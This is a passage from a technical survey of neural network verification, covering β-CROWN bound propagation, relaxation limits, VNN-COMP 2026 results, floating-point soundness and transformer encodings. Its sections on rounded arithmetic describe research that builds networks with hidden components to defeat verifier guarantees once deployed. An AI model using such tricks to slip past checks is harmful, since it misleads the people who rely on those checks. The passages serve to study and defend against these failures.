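An exact search may solve two LPs per neuron to get tight limits before branching, and then another for each subproblem. Both the number of LPs and the size of each one grow with the network.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared its method with BaBSR, an LP-based branch-and-bound program. On one CIFAR-10 network, BaBSR averaged 2,368 seconds per problem and examined about 1,020 subproblems, at about 2.3 seconds each. LP solvers are also hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor, so newer hardware did little to speed them up.

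### Passing linear bounds backwards

In the toy network from the first section, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), b = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y = a − 2b + 0.5. Suppose x₁ can take any value from 0 to 1 but x₂ is at most 0.25, and the task is to find an input with y ≥ 0.7. Bound propagation starts at the output and works back to the inputs:

1. **Write the output in terms of the last hidden layer.** Here y = a − 2b + 0.5.
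2. **Replace each unstable ReLU with a line.** An upper limit on y needs a line above a, which has a positive weight, and a line below b, which has a negative one. The weighted sum of a lies between −1 and 0.25, so the top edge of its triangle gives a ≤ 0.2(x₁ + x₂). For b, any line b ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) with a slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.
3. **Substitute.** This gives y ≤ (0.2 − 2α)x₁ + (0.2 + 2α)x₂ + 0.5.
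4. **Set each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger result.**

A deeper network repeats the second and third steps for each layer. The limits on each hidden neuron come from the same procedure, with that neuron treated as the output.

The result depends on the slope:

| Slope α | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.05 |

Setting α = 0 doesn't settle whether y can reach 0.7, but α = 0.1 proves that it can't. A program can find this slope with gradient steps. For slopes up to 0.1, the limit equals 0.75 − 1.5α, so its gradient is −1.5 and raising α lowers it. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the program can stop tuning at any time without risking a false proof. In this example, the best slope gives exactly the limit that an LP solver would find for the same relaxation.

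### Adding the conditions from each split

The true maximum of y in this box is 0.5, so y never reaches 0.55, but a limit of 0.6 is too loose to prove this and the program has to split. If a is off, y is at most 0.5. If a is on, then a = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and with a slope of 0 for b the limit is 0.75. Tuning the slope would prove this case, but suppose the program splits on b instead. With b on, y is at most 0.25. With b off, y equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the limit is still 0.75.

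The program now has no ReLUs left to split but still has no answer. The limit of 0.75 comes from the corner (1, 0.25), where b is actually on. No input in the box has a on and b off, because that would require x₂ to be at least 0.5. An LP solver would detect this, since its constraints include x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0. Plain bound propagation does not use these constraints, so earlier programs still needed an LP solver to guarantee completeness.

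β-CROWN multiplies each condition by a number β that is zero or more and adds the result to the bound. Both expressions are at least zero wherever the conditions hold, so the sum is still a valid upper limit there. Using the same β for both gives

y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 + β(2x₂ − 1) ≤ 0.75 − 0.5β

With β = 1 the limit is 0.25, which settles the question. Raising β further lowers the limit without end, which shows that this part contains no inputs.

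Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the LP when both methods use the same limits for the hidden neurons. Their program can also tune those limits along with the final bound, which the LP cannot do, so its bound is sometimes tighter.

### Speed on CIFAR-10 networks

The calculation consists mostly of matrix products, so a graphics processor can handle a large batch of subproblems at once. Using BaBSR's rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 2,250 subproblems per second on the network where BaBSR took 2.3 seconds per subproblem. A better splitting rule then reduced the number of subproblems. The table gives the average time and the share of timeouts for 100 problems on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. MIPplanet is a MILP-based solver.

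| Network | BaBSR (LP) | MIPplanet (MILP) | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,850 s, 68% | 118 s, 3% |
| Wide | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,417 s, 46% | 78 s, 2% |
| Deep | 2,751 s, 39% | 2,302 s, 40% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The figures for the older programs come from earlier papers, so different hardware may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of the 480-fold difference on the deep network.

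### The convex relaxation barrier

Computing bounds faster helps little if the relaxation is too loose. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much solving the usual relaxation exactly would achieve. They first proved that many existing methods, including CROWN, approximately solve the same convex problem, which relaxes each activation function separately. None of these methods can therefore give a better bound than the problem's exact solution. For ReLU networks, the problem is an LP built from the triangles described earlier.

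They then computed that solution for every test image by solving LPs for the lower and upper limits of each hidden neuron, one layer at a time, and then one LP for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

The table gives the share of MNIST test images left undecided, meaning the method could not prove them robust and an attack found no adversarial example. The attack is PGD for the two relaxed methods. The results in the MILP column come from Tjeng and colleagues' code, with a limit of one hour per image.

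| Network and training | Distance | Fast bounds | Optimal LPs | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 55% | 46% | 18% |
| One layer of 500, adversarial | 0.1 | 56% | 49% | 16% |
| Two layers of 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| Two layers of 100, certified | 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 0% |

Solving the relaxation to optimality settled only about ten more images per hundred on the first three networks, and left nearly half undecided. These networks have at most 500 hidden neurons, so small networks have this problem too. Certified training almost removes the problem because it trains the network to have tight bounds under this kind of relaxation.

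A second experiment compared the distance within which the LPs could prove robustness with the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times the LP distance. This experiment used only ten images per dataset because it required solving the LPs at many distances.

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting ReLUs into their active and inactive cases, since a ReLU with a fixed state needs no relaxation. On 200 images, plain bound propagation proved one adversarially trained MNIST network robust for 1%, while β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image on average. PGD attacks showed that the network could be robust for at most 76.5%, so 6% remained undecided. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation, proved robustness for 43.4%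 and took more than 20 hours per image.

### Constraints that connect several neurons

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately using its weighted sum. An earlier example added a third neuron to the toy network, with the weighted sum a + b − 1.2. The LP relaxation put the upper limit of this sum at 0.3, because the best separate limits, a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, allow a + b to reach 1.5. A single inequality on both neurons is enough to prove, as the exact MILP did, that the third neuron is always off:

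a + b ≤ x₁

It holds in all four triangles, and x₁ is at most 1.

Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes too much computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a small selection and use ordinary bounds for the rest. To choose the neurons, they use the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split, because these rules identify neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. They added the method to Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks, where it solved 49% more problems than the basic version and reduced the running time by 17%. They compared only methods within Marabou, so the results don't show how it compares with α,β-CROWN.

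Another option is to keep relaxing each neuron separately but use more information about it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter single-neuron relaxation and a fast propagation algorithm that uses it. On a set of standard test networks, the algorithm did better than the optimal LPs in Salman and colleagues' framework.

### Cutting planes with and without a MILP solver

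Cutting planes can also constrain several neurons together, and MILP solvers generate them automatically. Bound propagation could not use them until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which takes cuts from a MILP solver and adds them to the bound computation. A valid cut excludes no real network behaviour, so the bounds remain correct. The MILP solver no longer has to finish the search, but it still has to process the network to produce the cuts.

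BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from the search itself. When branch and bound proves that a part contains no counterexample, it has ruled out a combination of on/off states. In the toy example, the program ruled out a on with b off. If z is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the corresponding cut is

z(a) + (1 − z(b)) ≤ 1

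or simply z(a) ≤ z(b). The program can then apply this cut to other parts of the search. A combination of only two or three states excludes far more of the search than one of twenty, so the most useful cuts come from parts that needed few splits. BICCOS solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, compares these tools on rented computers that all cost the same. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

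The table shows the top eight tools. The 2025 places come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 | LP or MILP solver named |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | 2 | – | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | none |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | Gurobi |
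| NNV | 5 | 5 | none |
| CORA | 6 | 4 | none |
| Bright | 7 | – | Gurobi |
| n2v | 8 | – | HiGHS (open source) |

All eight ran on a machine with a graphics processor, though NNV uses the graphics processor only for a method with probabilistic guarantees. Teams could instead choose a machine with twice as many processor cores and no graphics processor. Three of the seven tools did so in 2025, including PyRAT, but only three of thirteen in 2026. NeuralSAT fell to fourth place partly because the organisers marked 94 of its answers as incorrect.

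Vibecheck is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, using mostly the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as possibly new.

Three of the top four tools still use the commercial solver Gurobi, and two lower-ranked tools, ACT and nnenum, offer it as an option. None of the thirteen tools lists CPLEX. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses Gurobi to solve a MILP in Tjeng and colleagues' formulation. It computes the neuron limits by bound propagation, whereas MIPVerify computed the harder ones with LPs.

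### Which networks the winner could handle

In the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems, about 6%, undecided. Its results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
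| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Sun and colleagues had given up on LPs for this network. The comparison needs care, because some of the 18 problems allow only one pixel to change, and few ReLUs can switch in response to such a small change. All 18 results are proofs, so none gives a tester a new input.

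Smaller networks can be much harder to verify. A new benchmark uses six convolutional networks from certified training for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Its creator, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% for the network with the most timeouts. The competition then used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN left 22 undecided. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude images that plain bound propagation can settle, so a smaller share would be undecided in an unfiltered set.

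### How many counterexamples needed a search

Most verifiers try a quick attack before starting branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues don't record which of the two produced each counterexample, but the results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, provide an estimate. It looks for counterexamples only with PGD and never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN.

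Even this figure probably understates what an attack can do. SuperSimple returned no answers on several benchmarks, which suggests that it couldn't process those networks. On the twelve benchmarks where it found any counterexamples, it found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,036. More than half of each total comes from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, where each tool found 662.

PGD did worse on problems with deliberately hidden solutions. One benchmark encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof for Reluplex. SuperSimple found counterexamples for 34 of the 50 solvable puzzles, while α,β-CROWN found them for all 50. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. Some of those may have come from stronger attacks rather than branch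 and bound.

A tester can therefore find most of the failing inputs with an attack that takes a small part of the computing time. The verifier finds a few more and proves in many other cases that no failing input exists, so the tester can stop looking there.

### E-Globe: searching for the worst input

A bound that stays above the threshold doesn't come with a real input. *E-Globe*, by Li and colleagues, pairs β-CROWN's bounds with a stronger search for such inputs. Like Fischetti and Jo, it splits each unstable neuron's weighted sum into a positive part p and a negative part q. Instead of a 0–1 variable, it uses the condition

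p · q = 0

which forces at least one part to be zero. This turns the MILP into a problem with only continuous variables but curved constraints. An interior-point solver can find a good solution quickly, although it may settle in a local optimum. Any solution that meets the conditions exactly describes what the real network does with that input. In practice the solver allows a product of up to 0.00001, which has a negligible effect on the output.

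The full method repeats this search during branch and bound. It also favours splits that match the on/off states of the best input found so far, since the true worst case is often nearby. After each split the solver restarts from its previous solution, which made it two to five times as fast in one example. The program stops when it finds a counterexample, proves the property, or narrows the gap between the best input and the bound to a chosen size ε. The last option means the method isn't strictly complete.

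Li and colleagues measured the correct label's lead over a chosen wrong label and compared the smallest lead each method found with the true minimum. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, the average gap was 0.003 for the new search and 0.204 for PGD. They also report that PGD gave an upper bound for only 42% of the images, but they counted only runs that found an adversarial example. Any input PGD reaches gives a valid upper bound, so this percentage is of little use for comparing the methods.

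PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image. The new search usually took up to 30 seconds on networks with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons. The MILP solver could be faster on small problems, but above about 120 unstable neurons it was typically 100 times slower than the new search and often reached its time limit of 2,500 seconds. The networks were modest, with only 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the experiments don't show whether the search would work on a network the size of VGG16.

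## Solver answers that fail when the real network is run

LP and MILP solvers work on equations that describe a network, and they use limited-precision arithmetic. An input can satisfy every constraint in the solver and still not produce the required behaviour when the tester runs the network on it. The discrepancy is usually tiny, but a solver that minimizes the change to an input tends to return inputs where a tiny discrepancy can change the network's behaviour.

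### Solver tolerances

Computers round most results, so a solver that required every constraint to hold exactly would reject good solutions. By default, Gurobi lets a solution break a constraint by up to 0.000001 and lets a whole-number variable be up to 0.00001 away from a whole number, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. CPLEX also uses 0.000001 for constraints by default, and users can choose any value from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1, according to IBM's *feasibility tolerance* page.

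These tolerances can make an impossible problem look solvable. No number is both at most 0 and at least 10⁻¹⁰, but x = 0 meets both conditions within the tolerance. Gurobi may therefore report such a problem as feasible or infeasible, and the answer can depend on settings such as presolve.

The tolerance on whole-number variables can cause larger errors in ReLU networks. In the big-M constraint x ≤ U·z, z = 0 should force a neuron's output x to zero, but the solver also accepts z = 0.00001 as zero. A neuron that should be off can therefore output up to 0.1 in the solver's model if U is 10,000, but at most 0.00001 if U is 1. A tighter bound U reduces this error as well as speeding up the search. Indicator constraints avoid the large constant, but Gurobi warns that they often take more processing time.

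In some optimization models, small errors grow as the solver works, and the solution can violate constraints by more than the tolerance. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* recommends checking the violations in an LP solution, but says that no simple method can confirm that a MILP solution is optimal. Running the network can confirm that an input produces the intended output, but the claim that no closer input exists still depends on the solver's arithmetic.

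### Inputs on the decision boundary

A solver that minimises distance stops at the point where the label changes. In the toy network from the first section, the LP for the seed (0.6, 0.2) returns (0.525, 0.275), where y is exactly 0 and the label is "yes" only because the network counts zero as "yes". The solver would also accept an input with y = −0.000001, which the network labels "no".

Requiring y > 0 would not solve this because, as Gurobi points out, the tolerance makes "less than" and "at most" indistinguishable in practice. The user has to choose a margin instead, as in the small LP solved by hand earlier. If the user requires y ≥ 0.001 and the solver finds no solution, inputs with y between 0 and 0.001 may still exist.

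### Rounding to whole pixel values

Bastani and colleagues added a margin to their LP because rounding the solver's fractional pixel values often undid the label change. The toy network shows how this happens. Suppose its two inputs are pixels, with grey levels p₁ and p₂ from 0 to 255. The seed is then p₁ = 153 and p₂ = 51. Near this seed,

y = 0.5 − 2(p₁ − p₂)/255

so the label is "yes" only if the two grey levels differ by at most 63.75. The LP's solution has exactly this difference, but rounding raises it to 64 and the label returns to "no".

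A margin can prevent this. Rounding changes each pixel by at most half a grey level, or 1/510, and a change in either pixel changes y by twice as much. Rounding both pixels can therefore lower y by at most 4/510, or about 0.0078. If the LP requires y to be at least that large, rounding will not change the label.

| Input | p₁ | p₂ | Largest change | y | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 153 | 51 | 0 | −0.3 | no |
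| LP solution | 133.875 | 70.125 | 0.0750 | 0 | yes |
| LP solution, rounded | 134 | 70 | 0.0745 | −0.0020 | no |
| LP solution with margin | 133.375 | 70.625 | 0.0770 | 0.0078 | yes |
| LP solution with margin, rounded | 133 | 71 | 0.0784 | 0.0137 | yes |

The repaired input is about 5% farther from the seed than the original LP solution. No closer whole-number input works here, because changing each pixel by at most 19 grey levels leaves a difference of at least 64.

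The worst-case margin adds one term for every pixel, so it can be much larger on a real image. A smaller margin will often work because rounding errors usually cancel in part, but it isn't guaranteed to. A MILP could instead restrict pixel values to whole numbers, which would add 784 integer variables for an MNIST digit.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) measured how rounding affected 20 tools with their default settings. Fourteen lost some of their adversarial examples, and eight lost more than half. The table shows the success rates of six tools.

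| Tool | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 100% | 10% |
| DeepXplore | 65% | 28% |
| Planet, a complete verifier | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | 42% | 0% |
| DeepConcolic | 2% | 2% |

The tools were run on different networks and images, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The result for MIPVerify comes from its introductory demo on 100 digits. DeepConcolic loses no test inputs because it rounds each image before checking the label.

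Rounding has almost no effect on FGSM here because its step is large (0.3). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, likewise notes that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a step of 0.1 but does matter for attacks that make much smaller changes. When rounding weakens an adversarial example, the paper repairs it by changing one pixel at a time, using only whole-number values.

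Rounding can also push an image past the distance limit. A limit of 0.3 equals 76.5 grey levels, so a pixel that changes by the full amount may be rounded to a change of 77. When Bu and colleagues used FGSM, they avoided this by setting the limit to 76/255.

Bu and colleagues point out that a complete verifier is no longer complete when images must have whole-number pixel values. It may return an image with fractional pixel values as a counterexample even if the network labels every whole-number image in the neighbourhood correctly. A proof of robustness still holds, because it covers every image in the neighbourhood, including the whole-number ones.

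### Rounded arithmetic inside the network

The network's own calculations also involve rounding. Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while Gurobi calculates with 64-bit numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one binary digit too many for the 32-bit format and rounds back to 2²⁴. The order of operations matters too, since subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct result even with 32-bit numbers.

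A neuron may add hundreds of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on one machine if parallel processors finish in a different order.

Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested gave guarantees that failed once these networks were deployed. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round. But these networks were designed to fool verifiers, so the results don't show how often guarantees fail for ordinary networks.

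### Adversarial examples that a verifier had ruled out

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained two small convolutional networks for robustness, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and verified them using MIPVerify with Gurobi. They then ran the networks with five convolution implementations available in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

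One attack lowers the brightness of each test image until the network only just passes MIPVerify's robustness check around that image. It then uses the verifier to find the permitted input that comes closest to getting a wrong label, makes tiny random changes to that input, and checks whether the running network mislabels the result.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, on five implementations, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial example although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. Of these 82 cases, 66 were on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST, and 32 came from the implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method called Winograd convolution. In 18 cases, the network already gave the verifier's input a wrong label before any random changes.

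Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures don't measure the error rate of ordinary proofs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations of robustness guarantees even around unaltered test images.

Looser verifiers can be harder to exploit in this way. The bound-propagation method CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify cases so close to the boundary. But when Jia and Rinard also designed the network themselves, they made CROWN give a false guarantee too.

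They consider several remedies:

- **A safety buffer.** A developer could verify a distance of 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. This gives no guarantee, because a network can magnify small errors by any factor.
- **Exact fractions in the solver.** This would probably be too slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also calculates exactly.
- **Bounds that include rounding errors.** These can be valid for a particular implementation, but switching to a faster convolution method could invalidate them.
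- **Coarser numbers in the network.** If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are large enough, rounding can remove the numerical errors completely. The developer then has to train and verify a different kind of network.

### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

When tools in the 2025 verification competition gave conflicting results, the tool that reported a counterexample had to supply a valid input. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers checked the counterexample by recomputing its output with ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in a standard file format, instead of relying on the output the tool reported. The rules still allowed inputs and outputs to miss their limits by a small amount.

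This tolerance meant that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the toy network, y never exceeds 1.5. Suppose the task is to find an input with y of at least 1.50005, and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool correctly proves that no such input exists. Another returns (1, 1), where y is 1.5, and this counts as a counterexample because it is within the tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must now satisfy the original limits with no tolerance, and the organisers run the network on it with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor. If the output also meets its conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claim that none exists. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. It still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a tool that claimed none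 exists. The input (1, 1) would fall into this class.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Under it, two tools can still earn points for opposite answers in a borderline case. The reference run also rounds its results, so they may differ from those of the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible within the competition, but another version or machine could give a different verdict on an input very close to the boundary.

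Most counterexamples from the competition are not this fragile. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated two of the competition's older benchmarks into C and reran the recorded counterexamples. They could still reproduce a violation for 206 of 208 properties. For the other two, none of the 11 recorded counterexamples worked.

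### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including the rounding in every operation. Software verifiers, which find bugs in ordinary programs, can do this in principle. They can catch faults that do not exist in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) should never decrease as x increases, but with 32-bit numbers it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

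Manino and colleagues created NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well software verifiers handle neural networks. It contains 912 verification problems in C. The property being checked holds in 450 of them and fails in the other 462. They established most of the answers in advance, either through the design of the problem or by trying every possible 32-bit input. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per problem.

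On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The share of correct answers fell sharply once the problems involved whole networks:

| Type of problem | Size | Average share correct |
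|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 2–10 values | 42% |
| Networks with a limited rate of change | 2 layers of 4–24 neurons | 9.8% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 1–4 layers of 4–1,024 neurons | 6.6% |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 2 layers of 64–256 neurons | 3% |
| Probability networks from VNN-COMP | 2–3 layers of 32–64 neurons | 0% |

Manino and colleagues find that current software verifiers can handle networks of up to about 64 to 512 neurons. Only CBMC solved any of the control problems, and it solved 80 of 296. On the networks with a limited rate of change, ESBMC proved properties only for layers of four neurons. For wider layers it found some counterexamples but no proofs, so these tools may be slightly more useful to testers than to certifiers.

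The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 problems but gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave none but solved only 114.

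## Transformers and language models

LP and MILP encodings work because a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, multiply variables together and use curved functions, so they have no such regions. Language models also read and write text, which makes it hard to define a small change to the input or a wrong answer. Researchers have applied verifiers to small image transformers and to single parts of a language model. For whole language models, they rely on search and sampling instead.

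### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A transformer combines information from different tokens with attention heads. From each token, a head computes three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. It then updates a token in three steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token it can see, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After scaling, this gives one score per visible token.
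2. It applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. This gives positive attention weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results.

A transformer layer runs several heads side by side and then passes each token through a small ordinary network.

### Products of variables

A linear program can multiply a variable by a fixed weight, but not by another variable. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so each attention score is a sum of products of variables. Quadratic constraints can encode these scores exactly if the solver accepts them, but the search is harder than for ReLUs.

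Suppose w = q · k, where q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest linear limits are:

- w ≤ 1 + q − k and w ≤ 1 − q + k
- w ≥ q + k − 1 and w ≥ −q − k − 1

At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but these limits allow any value from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of q at zero halves the largest possible error, and each further split halves it again. One split makes a ReLU exact, but a product needs 20 successive splits to bring the error below 0.000001.

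Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if every number in both tokens can vary within its own range. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range once a score can vary by between about 1 and 2.

The problem becomes easy if the token that supplies the query stays fixed, because each score then depends on only one changing token. Ataei also gives an exact method for lists of permitted replacements, such as synonyms. Let s be a token's score and h its value in the direction of interest. The head's output is at least λ exactly when

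Σ eˢ(h − λ) ≥ 0

Each token contributes its own term, so a program can choose the best replacement at each position separately. With ten candidates at each of 50 positions, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts but only 500 terms to compute for each value of λ. By trying different values of λ, the program finds the maximum and the replacements that reach it. If the query token also has ten candidates, the program repeats the search ten times. The result is a real test input, but only for one head. Later layers combine many heads, and the terms no longer separate.

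### Softmax and other curved functions

A MILP cannot represent softmax exactly, because an exponential curve has no straight pieces. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) avoids this problem by studying transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax. Attention still multiplies variables together, so the encoding is a MILP with quadratic constraints. The experiments used lane-departure warning networks with about 1,600 neurons and 14 × 10 input values. Some inputs took more than an hour even after improvements that made the solver about ten times as fast. The answers are exact only for networks that use sparsemax. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that theoretical work sometimes goes further and uses "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens.

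Softmax is easier to handle than the products. If each score can vary independently between known limits, then in the worst case the tokens with the highest values have scores at one end of their ranges, and all the others have scores at the opposite end. A program can find this case by sorting the tokens by value and trying each dividing line. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves this problem exactly, taking 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial in small experiments, compared with 0.06 to 19.2 seconds for two kinds of relaxation. However, real scores are not independent, since they all depend on the same query.

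Language models contain other curved functions. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. It also divides each token's numbers by a measure of how much they vary. A MILP can approximate such curves with straight pieces, but more accuracy requires more 0–1 variables.

### The size of one GPT-2 layer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and represents a token as 768 numbers, and the small network after the heads has 3,072 hidden neurons. A layer therefore stores 4 × 768² weights for attention and 2 × 768 × 3,072 for the small network, or about 7.1 million. These weights take up only 28 MB, but a solver needs separate equations for every token, so each weight appears once per token. The table estimates the size of one layer's encoding for a short text and for the longest text GPT-2 accepts.

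| | 100 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Variables for tokens and neurons | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Attention scores and weights | 121,000 | 13 million |
| Products of two variables | 7.8 million | 806 million |
| GELU curves | 307,000 | 3.1 million |
| Nonzero coefficients from the stored weights | 708 million | 7.2 billion |

The number of products in attention grows with the square of the text's length because each token attends to all the earlier ones. Approximating each GELU with 32 straight pieces takes at least five 0–1 variables, or about 1.5 million for one layer and 100 tokens. In Fischetti and Jo's experiments, CPLEX already had trouble with 70 such variables. The model has twelve such layers, and some current open-weight models are thousands of times larger.

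### Tokens, long replies and wrong answers

A mixed-integer linear program can encode discrete tokens exactly by using one 0–1 variable for each permitted token at each position and requiring one variable per position to equal 1 and the rest to equal 0. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so allowing any token at 100 positions requires about 5 million of these variables. Allowing only ten synonyms at each position reduces the number to 1,000.

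A small change is harder to define for text than for images. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" can reverse the meaning by changing a single token, while a paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if every token changes. The usual oracle for images, which assumes that nearby inputs have the same correct label, therefore doesn't apply to text. A verifier can instead search the continuous embedding space around a text, but most points in that space don't correspond to any text.

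The verification competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, illustrates the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues describe how its creators altered characters and words in each sentence, used the language model Vicuna to rewrite whole sentences, and converted all the versions into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier searches the smallest box that contains these lists. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But it examined only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not the language model that converts the sentences, so a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

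A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again, so each new token in the reply adds variables to every layer. If the tester specifies the full reply in advance, the condition is still linear, because it only requires the specified token's score to be at least as high as every other score at each step. If the reply is free, each step also needs a 0–1 variable for every token in the vocabulary, or about 10 million for a reply of 200 tokens. Many chatbots choose among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. The property then concerns a probability instead of a single output.

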